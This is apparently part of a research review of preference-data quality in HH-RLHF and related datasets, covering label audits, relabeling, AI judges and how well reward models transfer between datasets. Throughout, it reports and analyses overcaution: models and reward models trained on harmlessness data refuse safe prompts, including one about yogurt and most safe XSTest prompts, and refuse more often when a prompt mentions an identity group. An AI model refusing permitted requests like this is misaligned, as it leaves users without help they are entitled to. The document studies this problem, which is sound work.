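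The exact shares depend on the categories. An ordinary answer to an innocent question, such as whether time flows only forward, fits none of them well, so the share of responses that nobody would object to may be higher than 11.8%. The shares also depend on the readers, who were the paper's own authors, and each conversation's label came from a single reading. When they labeled 400 conversations a second time, the two readings matched about 70% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.50). In one conversation, an assistant wished the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one reader found harmful and another acceptable. The totals hardly changed, however, with 184 responses labeled unhelpful in one reading and 183 in the other. The percentages are therefore more reliable than the label on any single conversation, although readers who devised the categories together may also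 share a bias.

The auditors applied the same scheme to two related datasets. They judged 62% of 58 harmlessness examples from the small HHH benchmark acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. BeaverTails's own safety labels mark 45% of the preferred responses as harmful, close to the figure for HH-RLHF. But when the auditors ran a classifier trained on their own labels over the harmless BeaverTails responses, it marked only 19% as unhelpful. In HH-RLHF, 79% of the responses that were not harmful were unhelpful (44.5 out of 56.3). The classifier makes mistakes, but a gap this large suggests that sounding confused is a much better sign of a "harmless" response in HH-RLHF than in BeaverTails. A reward model could easily learn that sign from HH-RLHF, even though it might be useless on BeaverTails.

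### What models learn from these labels

The auditors also trained models on the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. They chose three older models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had not had extensive safety training, so any caution would come from HH-RLHF. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

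The test was XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the Terminator films. The table gives the share of responses the auditors counted as refusals, first for safe prompts and then for unsafe ones.

| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
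| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data made every model refuse far more unsafe prompts, so the models learned something about safety from its labels. They also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts. Many of these refusals look more like confusion than caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised and said it did not understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the fully trained GPT-2 model's responses, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on the helpfulness data. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their refusal counts can include responses in which the model tried to answer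 and failed.

They attribute the apologies to the many chosen responses in which the assistant had failed. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, since none of the three training sets leaves out only those responses.

Identity terms had a clearer effect. The fully trained GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing prompts with identity terms from the training data reduced such refusals for almost every group, but it did not make the models consistently better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones on XSTest as a whole. The gap between the refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts shrank slightly for GPT-2, shrank more for Pythia and grew slightly for OPT. All three models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might rely less on single words.

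### Relabeling with a "both are bad" option

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether workers had picked the right response, which the audit of chosen responses had not done. Three members of their lab relabeled 160 random HH-RLHF pairs, 80 from each part, and could pick a response or answer "both are good" or "both are bad." By majority vote, they preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. All three gave different answers in fewer than 5% of pairs. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.46.

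The lab members endorsed the original choice in at most half of the pairs, since the remaining 50% also includes pairs where they liked both responses. When they preferred one response, they reversed the original label at least a third of the time (25 out of 75). By the formula above, two sets of judges with the same standard and an error rate of 21% each would disagree that often. The sample is small, so the 25% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

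Some of the original labels were plainly mistaken. One user called board games a great idea for a date and asked for other recommendations. The worker chose a response that offered to invent another game over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

In other pairs, the label is harder to call an error. A user with books in EPUB format wanted a program to read them aloud. The chosen response asked about the user's budget and preferred format, while the rejected one named two programs. Yeh and colleagues list this as a case of different criteria, since asking may lead to a better recommendation and naming programs saves time. The wine stain example involves much the same choice, between a clarifying question and a list of steps.

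Of the pairs with low agreement among the three lab members, Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% to different thresholds (for instance, how much harm is too much), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to clear mislabeling. They give no breakdown for the reversed labels, where clear mistakes are presumably more common.

Some of the reversals in the harmlessness half may also have occurred because the lab members answered a different question from the workers. Workers on the harmlessness task only had to identify the more harmful response, while the lab members decided which response was "better" and could weigh helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit.

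### Automated tags and three AI judges

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo tag all 160,800 pairs in the HH-RLHF training data, with the helpful and harmless parts combined. The model answered yes-or-no questions about each response separately, including whether it was helpful and whether it was harmless. It tagged 94% of chosen responses and 90% of rejected ones as harmless, and 78% of chosen responses and 70% of rejected ones as helpful. In 73% of pairs, the two responses received identical tags for helpfulness and harmlessness, so those tags don't show which response was better.

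Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used AI judges to look for wrong labels in the HH-RLHF test data. They first searched for labels that clashed with those on similar prompts. For each test pair, they found 15 others with similar prompts, showed them one at a time as examples to the language model Qwen3.5-9B, and measured how much each example changed the model's probability for the response the worker had chosen. They flagged the 450 pairs (of 8,552) with the most unusual results and matched each with the similar pair that counted most strongly against its label.

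An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then saw both preference pairs and decided whether at least one label was objectively wrong. In one case, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. One response suggested trying to drive as a test, and the other suggested taking the bus or an Uber. The worker chose the first, and the judge called this label wrong, which is hard to dispute.

Song and colleagues also gave the cases to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. In the 448 cases with valid verdicts from all three, Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4%, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict in only 48%. If each had reached its verdicts at random, at its own rate, they would still have agreed in

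$$0.384 \times 0.350 \times 0.252 + 0.616 \times 0.650 \times 0.748 \approx 0.33$$

of the cases. Any two of the judges agreed in 60% to 68%, which makes kappa about 0.3 at best. That is lower than the figures for the human relabelers, although the comparison is unfair to the AI judges because Song and colleagues had picked out unusual cases.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What the judges saw | Judges | Result |
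|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Safety Bundle* | About 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part | One author each | 43.7% harmful, 44.5% unhelpful |
| Yeh and colleagues | 160 random pairs from both parts | Three lab members | 25% reversed, 25% both bad |
| Revel and colleagues | Every training pair from both parts | GPT-4 Turbo | 94% of chosen and 90% of rejected responses harmless |
| Song and colleagues | 448 cases selected for conflicting labels | Three language models | Same verdict from all three in 48% |

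The sharpest contrast is between the auditors, who found 44% of chosen responses harmful, and GPT-4 Turbo, which found 6%. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 Turbo's figure is a share of all the training data, and the harmlessness part makes up only about 26% of that data. Even if all the chosen responses that GPT-4 Turbo tagged as harmful were in the harmlessness part, they would be about 22% of it, which is half the auditors' figure.

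The rest must come from differences in the standards and the judges. GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether the last response was "harmless to the human" in the conversation. Advice on robbing a neighbour's house might pass that test, because the neighbour is not in the conversation. The auditors counted any explicit answer to a harmful request as harmful. The lab members' judgments are closer to GPT-4 Turbo's. The lab members called both responses bad in about 40 pairs, and Yeh and colleagues attributed 39% of these, or about 16 pairs, to harmful suggestions. If all 16 came from the harmlessness half, they make up a fifth of it.

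The estimates of how many labels are wrong also depend on what the judges were asked. The lab members reversed 25%, but they could do so on a mild preference. Song and colleagues told their judges not to change labels on toss-ups, and Gemini judged 18.4% of randomly chosen test labels wrong, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. GPT-4 Turbo contradicted the worker in only about 8% of all pairs, mainly because its yes-or-no tags often ended in a tie. The 48% is how often three judges agreed with one another on unusual cases, so it is neither an error rate nor an estimate for the whole dataset.

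### A safety scorer on UltraFeedback

*Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with two general reward models and a safety scorer trained on BeaverTails. One general model reproduced 73.0% of the labels and the other, ArmoRM, reproduced 74.6%. The safety scorer, which is a component of ArmoRM, reproduced only 45.2%.

The difference of nearly 30 points between the whole of ArmoRM and its safety component is good evidence that UltraFeedback labels do not measure safety. It is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that the labels favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety, because that claim depends on the 45.2% being below chance, which could have at least two other explanations.

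**Safety may rarely be at stake.** For a request to summarise an article, both responses are normally safe, and a safety scorer has nothing relevant to compare. Suppose that safety matters in a share $s$ of the pairs, that the scorer agrees with the label on a share $q$ of those, and that its choices on the rest are no better than coin flips. Its overall agreement is then

$$0.5(1 - s) + sq$$

For agreement to be 45.2%, $s$ must be at least 9.6% if the labels go against safety every time it matters, and about 19% if they do so three times out of four. These shares seem high for a general-purpose dataset. But with 500 pairs, the true agreement could be from about 41% to just under 50%, and at the upper end a handful of pairs would be enough. The result is therefore compatible with either a strong conflict between helpfulness and safety or almost none.

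**The scorer may be out of its domain.** BeaverTails is about harmful requests, so the scorer's choices on ordinary prompts may depend on features that have little to do with safety, such as length. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which is related to BeaverTails, the safer response is usually the shorter one. Le and colleagues found that the chosen response is longer in 56% of UltraFeedback pairs. A scorer that always chose the shorter response would therefore agree with about 44% of the labels, close to the observed 45.2%. Nobody has shown that the BeaverTails scorer works this way.

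A better test would use only the UltraFeedback pairs in which one response is clearly less safe than the other, and check the scorer against human safety judgments on them. If the scorer matched those judgments and still contradicted most of the labels, the stronger reading would be right. Comparing pairs of similar length would also help.

### AI judges as arbiters

Even a capable language model needs a rubric to judge pairs from different datasets, and someone has to choose that rubric. Song and colleagues' guidelines put harmlessness above helpfulness. Revel and colleagues did the opposite when they turned GPT-4 Turbo's tags into preferences, ranking a response tagged helpful but harmful above one tagged harmless but unhelpful. If a refusal and a set of burglary tips were tagged this way, Song and colleagues' rule would pick the refusal, and Revel and colleagues' rule would pick the tips.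 The second rule would therefore count a worker as wrong for choosing the refusal, as the harmlessness task instructed.

The arbiter can also decide a question that the dataset's creators left open, such as whether a response should ask questions or help directly. Song and colleagues count it as a labeling error to choose a response that asks unnecessary clarifying questions over one that helps directly. But Yeh and colleagues treat a preference for follow-up questions as a legitimate difference in criteria, and Anthropic's instructions gave credit for drawing out useful information. An arbiter that changes such labels replaces one definition of helpfulness with another, and the corrected dataset would not show that the definition had changed.

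When Song and colleagues asked Gemini to judge 99 training cases again, it gave the same verdict in 91% of them. It agreed with each of the other two models far less often on the test cases. Gemini applied a fairly stable standard that the other two did not fully share, so repeating the runs does not remove the disagreement. Yeh and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may split its choices about evenly when two responses differ only subtly.

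Different AI systems may also agree because they share biases. Revel and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's preferences with a public reward model's scores from before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF. When the reward model scored the chosen response higher both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the worker 86% of the time, excluding ties. When the reward model scored the rejected response higher both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the worker 34% of the time. Either those labels are bad, or the two models judge helpfulness and harmlessness by a shared standard that the workers did not use.

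Song and colleagues face the same difficulty. They report that three other language models disagreed with 73% to 83% of the labels that Gemini had called wrong, compared with about 37% of all test labels. They conclude that the benchmark penalises models for giving the better answer. But the three models also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. The flagging method partly selects labels that a language model finds unlikely, so the selection itself explains some of the high disagreement. They acknowledge that the models and the judges may share assumptions.

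Their training experiment provides evidence that relies less on the judges. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the HH-RLHF training data, including 3,869 pairs whose labels Gemini had called wrong. Late in training, the model still favoured the labeled response in only 41% of those pairs, compared with 71% in a clean sample. It had learned the opposite preference from the rest of the data despite training on the disputed labels, so many of those labels probably do conflict with what most HH-RLHF workers preferred. They may not be mistakes, however, because a minority of careful workers with a different idea of "helpful" would produce the same result.

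## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness are separate qualities in the data

Discriminant validity requires that measures of different qualities can be told apart. One way to test this is to train one reward model on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels, then have both score the same pairs of responses. The labels would duplicate each other if the models ranked nearly every pair the same way, and "harmless" would just mean "unhelpful" if they ranked nearly every pair in opposite ways.

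If helpfulness and harmlessness are distinct qualities, a model trained on "helpful" labels and one trained on "harmless" labels should agree more often on some requests than on others. When a user asks about pasta and both answers are safe, harmlessness gives no reason to prefer either, so the models should agree about half the time. They should agree less often on a request for help with a burglary, because the more complete answer is also more dangerous.

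### Worse than chance

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, and each contained 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other. Bai and colleagues concluded that the two aims are partly opposed, because harmlessness often limits how helpful a response can be.

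A model trained on helpfulness data should do badly on red-teaming conversations, because it gives high scores to the complete answers that workers marked as more harmful. But a model trained on harmlessness data has no such reason to do badly on ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe. If it had learned only to avoid harm, it would have no basis for choosing between two safe responses, and its accuracy would be about 50%. An accuracy far below that suggests that it learned to favour unhelpful responses in general. Training on this data encourages that preference, since nearly half of the chosen responses that the auditors read for *Beyond the Safety Bundle* were harmless only because the assistant had failed.

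Training on both parts together removed much of the problem, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). Adding a third kind of data, about the quality of summaries, did not reduce the large models' accuracy. Requests for summaries are also quite unlike ordinary conversation, so a difference in prompts does not by itself make two kinds of label interfere with each other.

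### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova made the same comparison with more varied tests. They trained each of six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, on the harmless part and on both. Using three random seeds for each combination gave 54 reward models. On safe XSTest prompts, a good reward model should score the answer above the refusal. The models trained only on harmlessness data did so for about 6% of prompts.

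The table restates their XSTest results as the share of pairs in which the refusal got the higher score.

| Training data | Dangerous prompts | Safe prompts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part only | 99% | 94% | 4 |
| Helpful part only | 12% | 9% | 3 |
| Both parts | 86% | 36% | 50 |

Models trained only on the harmlessness data favoured refusals for almost all prompts, dangerous or safe, while models trained only on the helpfulness data favoured them for almost none. Only the models trained on both parts learned something like what people usually expect of a harmless assistant, which is to refuse dangerous requests and answer the rest.

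The two kinds of single-label model were nearly opposites. If they ranked every pair of responses in the opposite order, their accuracies on any test made of such pairs would add up to 100%. On the 17 tests of this kind in RewardBench, the sums range from 86% to 119% and average 106%. Random guessing would also give sums of about 100%, but most of these accuracies are far from 50%.

This near-reversal may also explain a more surprising result on the adversarial tests, where the worse response looks helpful but does not do what the user asked. On four of these tests, the harmless-only models were right on 64% to 74% of pairs and the helpful-only models on 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive responses. However, on an easy test that pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, the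 harmless-only models scored the GPT-4 Turbo answer higher only 18% of the time. A model that tends to favour the less impressive response will do well on any test where the impressive one is wrong, so the adversarial results are weak evidence of robustness.

### What survives training on both parts

Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how much of what the single-label models got right the mixed models still got right. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. Retention is

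$$\frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Suppose that, in a test of ten pairs, the helpful-only model gets pairs 1 to 6 right, the harmless-only model gets 5 to 8 right, and the mixed model gets 1 to 5 and 9 right. The mixed model is right on five of the eight pairs that at least one single-label model got right, so retention is 5/8, or about 0.63. In the actual tests, retention averaged 0.62 for harmlessness and 0.57 for helpfulness. Individual tests ranged from 0.96 on ordinary instructions to 0.24 on adversarial ones.

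These retention figures are weaker evidence of interference than they appear to be. When two models are near-opposites, at least one of them is right on almost every pair, so retention is close to the mixed model's overall accuracy. On the adversarial test with a retention of 0.24, the mixed models were 21% accurate, about the same as the helpful-only models at 23%. The mixed models had mostly followed the helpfulness data, which makes up nearly three-quarters of HH-RLHF.

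Accuracy on HH-RLHF itself gives clearer evidence of interference. In SmolLM2, one of the two model families, the smallest model scored about 6 points lower when trained on both parts than models trained and tested on a single part. The largest scored only about 1 point lower, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that size helps. In the GPT-2 family, the largest and smallest models both lost about 5 points, so the same trend did not appear.

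To look for the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the models' neurons, the internal units whose activations determine the score. For each model, they listed the neurons with the highest average activation on its training data. Of all the neurons on the helpful-only and harmless-only lists, about half appeared on both, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which can explain only part of the difference in accuracy loss.

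Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons carry information that both kinds of training use in the same way or push scores in opposite directions. They used patching, which means copying activations from one model into another while the second model scores a response. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpful-only model and then from the harmless-only model. They recorded +1 if both changes moved a test result in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions.

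On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with about +0.4 for random neurons. If every case were scored as +1 or −1, an average of −0.5 would mean the effects were opposite in three out of four cases. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. Perhaps both kinds of training rely on the same information, such as whether a response is a refusal, but give it opposite weights.

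All 54 models are small by current standards, and larger models may separate helpfulness from harmlessness more easily. All 54 were also trained on HH-RLHF, so the conflict between the two could come from the aims themselves or from how Anthropic collected the data.

### Refusing to discuss yogurt

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained assistants to adjust to instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The rewards came from two GPT-2 models, one trained on each part of HH-RLHF. When the instructions strongly favoured harmlessness, the assistants refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, but a second one, which they had not used to train the assistants, penalised them.

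So the two measures of harmlessness also lack convergent validity on such questions. The flaw affected every training method that Lee and colleagues compared on HH-RLHF prompts, but it did not appear on BeaverTails prompts, which are harmful requests that a model should refuse. A developer who tested a harmlessness reward model only on dangerous requests would miss the flaw.

Lee and colleagues also had the two HH-RLHF reward models score the same responses, from an assistant that they had not yet trained on either reward. The two models ranked only 26.0% of pairs in the same order, and the rank correlation between their scores was −0.65. That is well short of an exact reversal, but it is more opposition than dangerous requests alone could produce. Suppose that 27% of the prompts came from red-teaming, as in the dataset as a whole, and that the two models disagreed about every one of those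 pairs. If they agreed half the time on the rest, overall agreement would be

$$0.27 \times 0 + 0.73 \times 0.5 \approx 0.37$$

The observed agreement is lower, so the two models must also have disagreed on many ordinary requests. Agreement was almost the same on BeaverTails prompts, at 26.1%.

Style probably contributes to the disagreement between the helpfulness and harmlessness models. Lee and colleagues also used a humour classifier that rewards brief, casual replies, and it agreed with the helpfulness model on only 38.3% of pairs from HH-RLHF. Safety probably doesn't explain this, because a joke is no safer than a detailed answer to a harmless question. The harmlessness model may also disagree with the helpfulness model partly because it favours short replies.

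### One score for two criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a label but that the reward model never receives, such as the criterion a judge was applying. When a developer trains a reward model to produce a single score from combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the model has to fit both kinds of label without any input indicating which is which.

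Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the dataset contains many comparisons between an answer and a refusal. Three-quarters of the labels come from judges of helpfulness, who prefer the answer 90% of the time. The rest come from judges of harmlessness, who prefer it 10% of the time. The answer then wins

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of log(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85. The helpfulness labels alone would give a gap of 2.2, and the harmlessness labels alone a gap of −2.2. A gap of 0.85 looks like a mild preference that everyone shares, but nobody in the example holds it. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed models' scores were closer to zero than those of the single-label models, even on pairs that the mixed models ranked correctly. This kind of blending would have that effect.

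With more than two responses, the combined score can reverse a majority preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. For example, a third response might suggest calling a locksmith, with 60% of judges ranking the three as instructions, locksmith, refusal, and 40% ranking them as locksmith, refusal, instructions. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, the instructions win 60% of their comparisons. The locksmith response wins 70%, because it loses to the instructions 60% of the time but always beats the refusal. It therefore gets the highest score, although most judges prefer the instructions. Without any refusals in the dataset, the instructions would come first, so the order of two responses can depend on which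 other responses the dataset contains.

In HH-RLHF, the context is only partly hidden, because the prompt usually reveals which task the worker had. The helpful part covers subjects such as cooking and holidays, and the harmless part covers subjects such as digital piracy and alcohol. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed models may first classify the conversation as one kind or the other and then apply the matching criterion. This classification would not be hard, since a detector that used a language model's activations and only ten harmful prompts as examples could rank a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random helpful one about 94% of the time.

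A model that works this way will make mistakes on safe prompts that sound dangerous. This may be why Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models still favoured refusals on 36% of safe XSTest prompts.

### Both labels on the same pair

PKU-SafeRLHF avoids some of these problems because each pair has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. The two labels have the same prompt, responses and annotator pool, so any difference between them has to come from the criterion or from error.

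The two labels sometimes favour the same response, as in the published example about bribing an official, and sometimes different ones, as in the example about stealing classified information. Agreement extends beyond a few odd cases. For a training experiment, *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* used only harmless data on which the two objectives were consistent, which left 9,733 entries, about 12% of the dataset. The rate of agreement is probably higher than that, because the selection also excluded malicious data.

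Ji and colleagues tested whether separate labels lead to better assistants. They also asked annotators for a single overall preference on the same pairs, which left the annotators to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness themselves. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat its untrained version.

| Assistant | Single label: helpfulness | Single label: harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
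|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Training with separate labels gave better results in every comparison, though the difference in Alpaca 1's harmlessness was negligible. But with separate labels, Ji and colleagues also used a different algorithm, which maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The results are better evidence that the two qualities are compatible, since every assistant improved on both.

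Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately also lets the developer decide later how much harm to accept for a more useful answer. With a single label, each annotator has already made that decision, and the dataset does not record how.

Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, mostly to fit its categories of harm. A harmlessness reward model trained on it would therefore have few examples like the question about yogurt, and might also learn that refusing is always safe. Paired labels show which criterion the annotator applied, but they give no information about requests missing from the dataset.

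### Conflict in the aims or in the data

Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable. A user who wants instructions for a bomb will find a refusal unhelpful, and complete instructions would be harmful however the data were labeled. On this view, the below-chance results reflect a real choice that developers have to make, and better data would make that choice clearer but would not remove it.

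*Beyond the Safety Bundle* objects that researchers often present flaws in HH-RLHF as an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues partly agree, since they blame their collection method for some of the trouble. Early in the project, their assistants recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that refusing is easy to learn and, if it counts as the least harmful response, hard to improve on. They had hoped for an assistant more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request is harmful and try to change the user's mind.

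If the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness lies in the aims themselves, it should disappear on innocent requests. If it comes from collecting the labels on separate prompts, with refusal as the safe answer, it should persist. In HH-RLHF it persists. Models trained only on the harmlessness data favour refusals on 94% of safe XSTest prompts, and the harmlessness reward favours refusing to discuss yogurt. Much of the opposition between the two labels therefore seems to come from how they were collected, although on dangerous requests the aims probably do conflict.

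Many possible responses also fall between a refusal and a full answer, and a dataset made up of those two types represents them badly. When a user asked Lee and colleagues' assistant which animals to hunt for fun, it refused at the fully harmless setting and listed animals at the fully helpful one. When the two qualities were weighted equally, it listed animals and told the user to check local laws and get a licence. That response is almost as helpful as the full answer, and refusing doesn't seem to prevent any harm that this advice wouldn't.

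To separate the two explanations, the same people would need to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness on ordinary, borderline and dangerous requests, with cautious answers among the responses. If the two ratings then conflicted only on the dangerous requests, HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels would have been measuring a general preference for refusal as well as the avoidance of harm.

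## How well reward models carry over between datasets

A harmlessness reward model that favours refusals in general can still do well on another harmlessness dataset if the judges there also preferred refusals. Le and colleagues trained reward models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, then tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two with the same label.

### The transfer matrix

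Le and colleagues trained reward models from two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The tables give the pairwise accuracy of the Llama reward models trained on the datasets' original labels. Bold figures are for test pairs from the dataset the model was trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF, helpful part | Tested on HelpSteer3-Preference | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
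| HH-RLHF, helpful part | **72.6%** | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 61.0% | **79.3%** | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | **77.3%** |

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF, harmless part | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | **89.3%** | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | **91.1%** |

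Every figure is well above chance, so the labels within each category have something in common. Transfer accuracies for the Qwen models were similar, ranging from 58.4% to 95.3%.

Transfer accuracy is hard to interpret by itself because some datasets' labels are easier to predict than others. It is more informative to measure how far the transferred model falls short of one trained on the target dataset. The HelpSteer3 model gets 61.0% on Anthropic's helpful pairs, while a model trained on Anthropic's own labels gets 72.6%, a shortfall of 11.7 points. Le and colleagues report an average shortfall of 5.22 points over all 24 transfers with both language models. Their figures average 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

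Harmlessness models carry over better on average than helpfulness models, with a shortfall of 2.0 points, even though the harmlessness rubrics have less in common. But this average combines very different results. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF fall short by 9.1 points on the other two datasets, slightly more than the helpfulness models do. Models trained on the other two datasets score 5.8 points *higher* on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on it. Between RAIL and the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the average shortfall is only 2.7 points, and these two datasets may share material. This is some evidence that differing rubrics are not the main obstacle, but the 2.0-point average is a poor summary of how well harmlessness carries over.

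The harmlessness tests also consist largely of dangerous or provocative requests, so they would not expose a model that refuses to discuss yogurt.

### Why the direction matters

The HelpSteer3 model gets 61.0% on Anthropic's helpful pairs, while the model trained on Anthropic's pairs gets 67.8% on HelpSteer3. Most of this difference arises because HelpSteer3's labels are easier to predict. The two models fall short of the models trained on the dataset being tested by almost the same amount, 11.7 and 11.6 points respectively. The difference is therefore little evidence that training on Anthropic's labels produces a more general model.

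Another reasonable measure of transfer is a model's above-chance accuracy on the other dataset, as a share of what a model trained on that dataset achieves. The HelpSteer3 model scores 11.0 points above chance on Anthropic's pairs, about 49% of the 22.6 points achieved by a model trained on them. The Anthropic model's share on HelpSteer3 is 61%. By this measure, Anthropic's data does transfer better, perhaps because it has more than six times as many training pairs (115,396 against 17,708).

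Of the three helpfulness datasets, UltraFeedback is the easiest for reward models trained on other datasets to predict. Its pairs often include the highest-scoring of four responses, so one response may be clearly better. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared the embeddings of paired responses and found many more closely matched pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Closely matched pairs are harder for any reward model to rank, even one that has learned the judges' preferences accurately.

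Harmlessness models carry over better from Anthropic's data to PKU-SafeRLHF than the other way around, even after adjusting for difficulty. The model trained on Anthropic's harmless part gets 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.4 points better than PKU-SafeRLHF's own model. The PKU-SafeRLHF model gets only 64.9% on Anthropic's pairs, 7.7 points worse than the model trained on Anthropic's data. A likely reason is that PKU-SafeRLHF mostly tests whether a reward model scores a safe response above an unsafe one, while Anthropic's data also includes pairs of two refusals, two harmful answers or two confused replies. If the PKU-SafeRLHF model were right on every clear-cut pair and guessed on the rest, it would reach 64.9% with only about 30% of Anthropic's pairs being clear-cut.

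Length alone cannot explain the good transfer to PKU-SafeRLHF, because always picking the shorter response would be right on at most 62% of its pairs.

### Which PKU-SafeRLHF label?

Ji and colleagues collected several kinds of preference, so the dataset's name alone is not enough to identify which label a study used. Le and colleagues used judgments of which response is safer, but these could have been either annotators' direct comparisons of harmlessness or pairs constructed from the safe-or-unsafe label on each response.

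Le and colleagues probably used a release called PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Their training set had 26,874 pairs, and *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes the release as having about 27,000 samples, though a similar size does not prove that they used it. The release labels each response safe or unsafe, and *Suan* builds its preference pairs from those labels. Le and colleagues removed pairs whose two responses had equal scores. If those scores were the safety labels, only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response would remain, and the test would be easy for any model that prefers refusals.

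The RAIL model's 96.5% accuracy also shows that few of the test labels can be random errors. If 10% of the labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would score about 90%.

It is therefore odd that the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scores only 89.3%. The training labels may be less clean than the test labels. Le and colleagues also trained Llama models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that a smaller model had relabeled, and these models scored between 90.8% and 93.9%, although the smaller model scored 85.9%. Relabeling seems to have removed something unhelpful from the original labels. The same happened with Qwen. So when a model trained on another dataset scores higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than the dataset's own model, the difference may partly reflect weaknesses in PKU-SafeRLHF as training data.

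### Where RAIL came from

RAIL and the harmless part of HH-RLHF may not be fully independent, despite their different names. Responsible AI Labs publishes RAIL-HH-10K, and "HH" is the usual abbreviation for Anthropic's dataset. Le and colleagues' training, validation and test sets for RAIL total 9,722 pairs, close to the 10K in that name. RAIL's prompts are also nearly as long on average as those in Anthropic's harmless part, and more than twice as long as PKU-SafeRLHF's.

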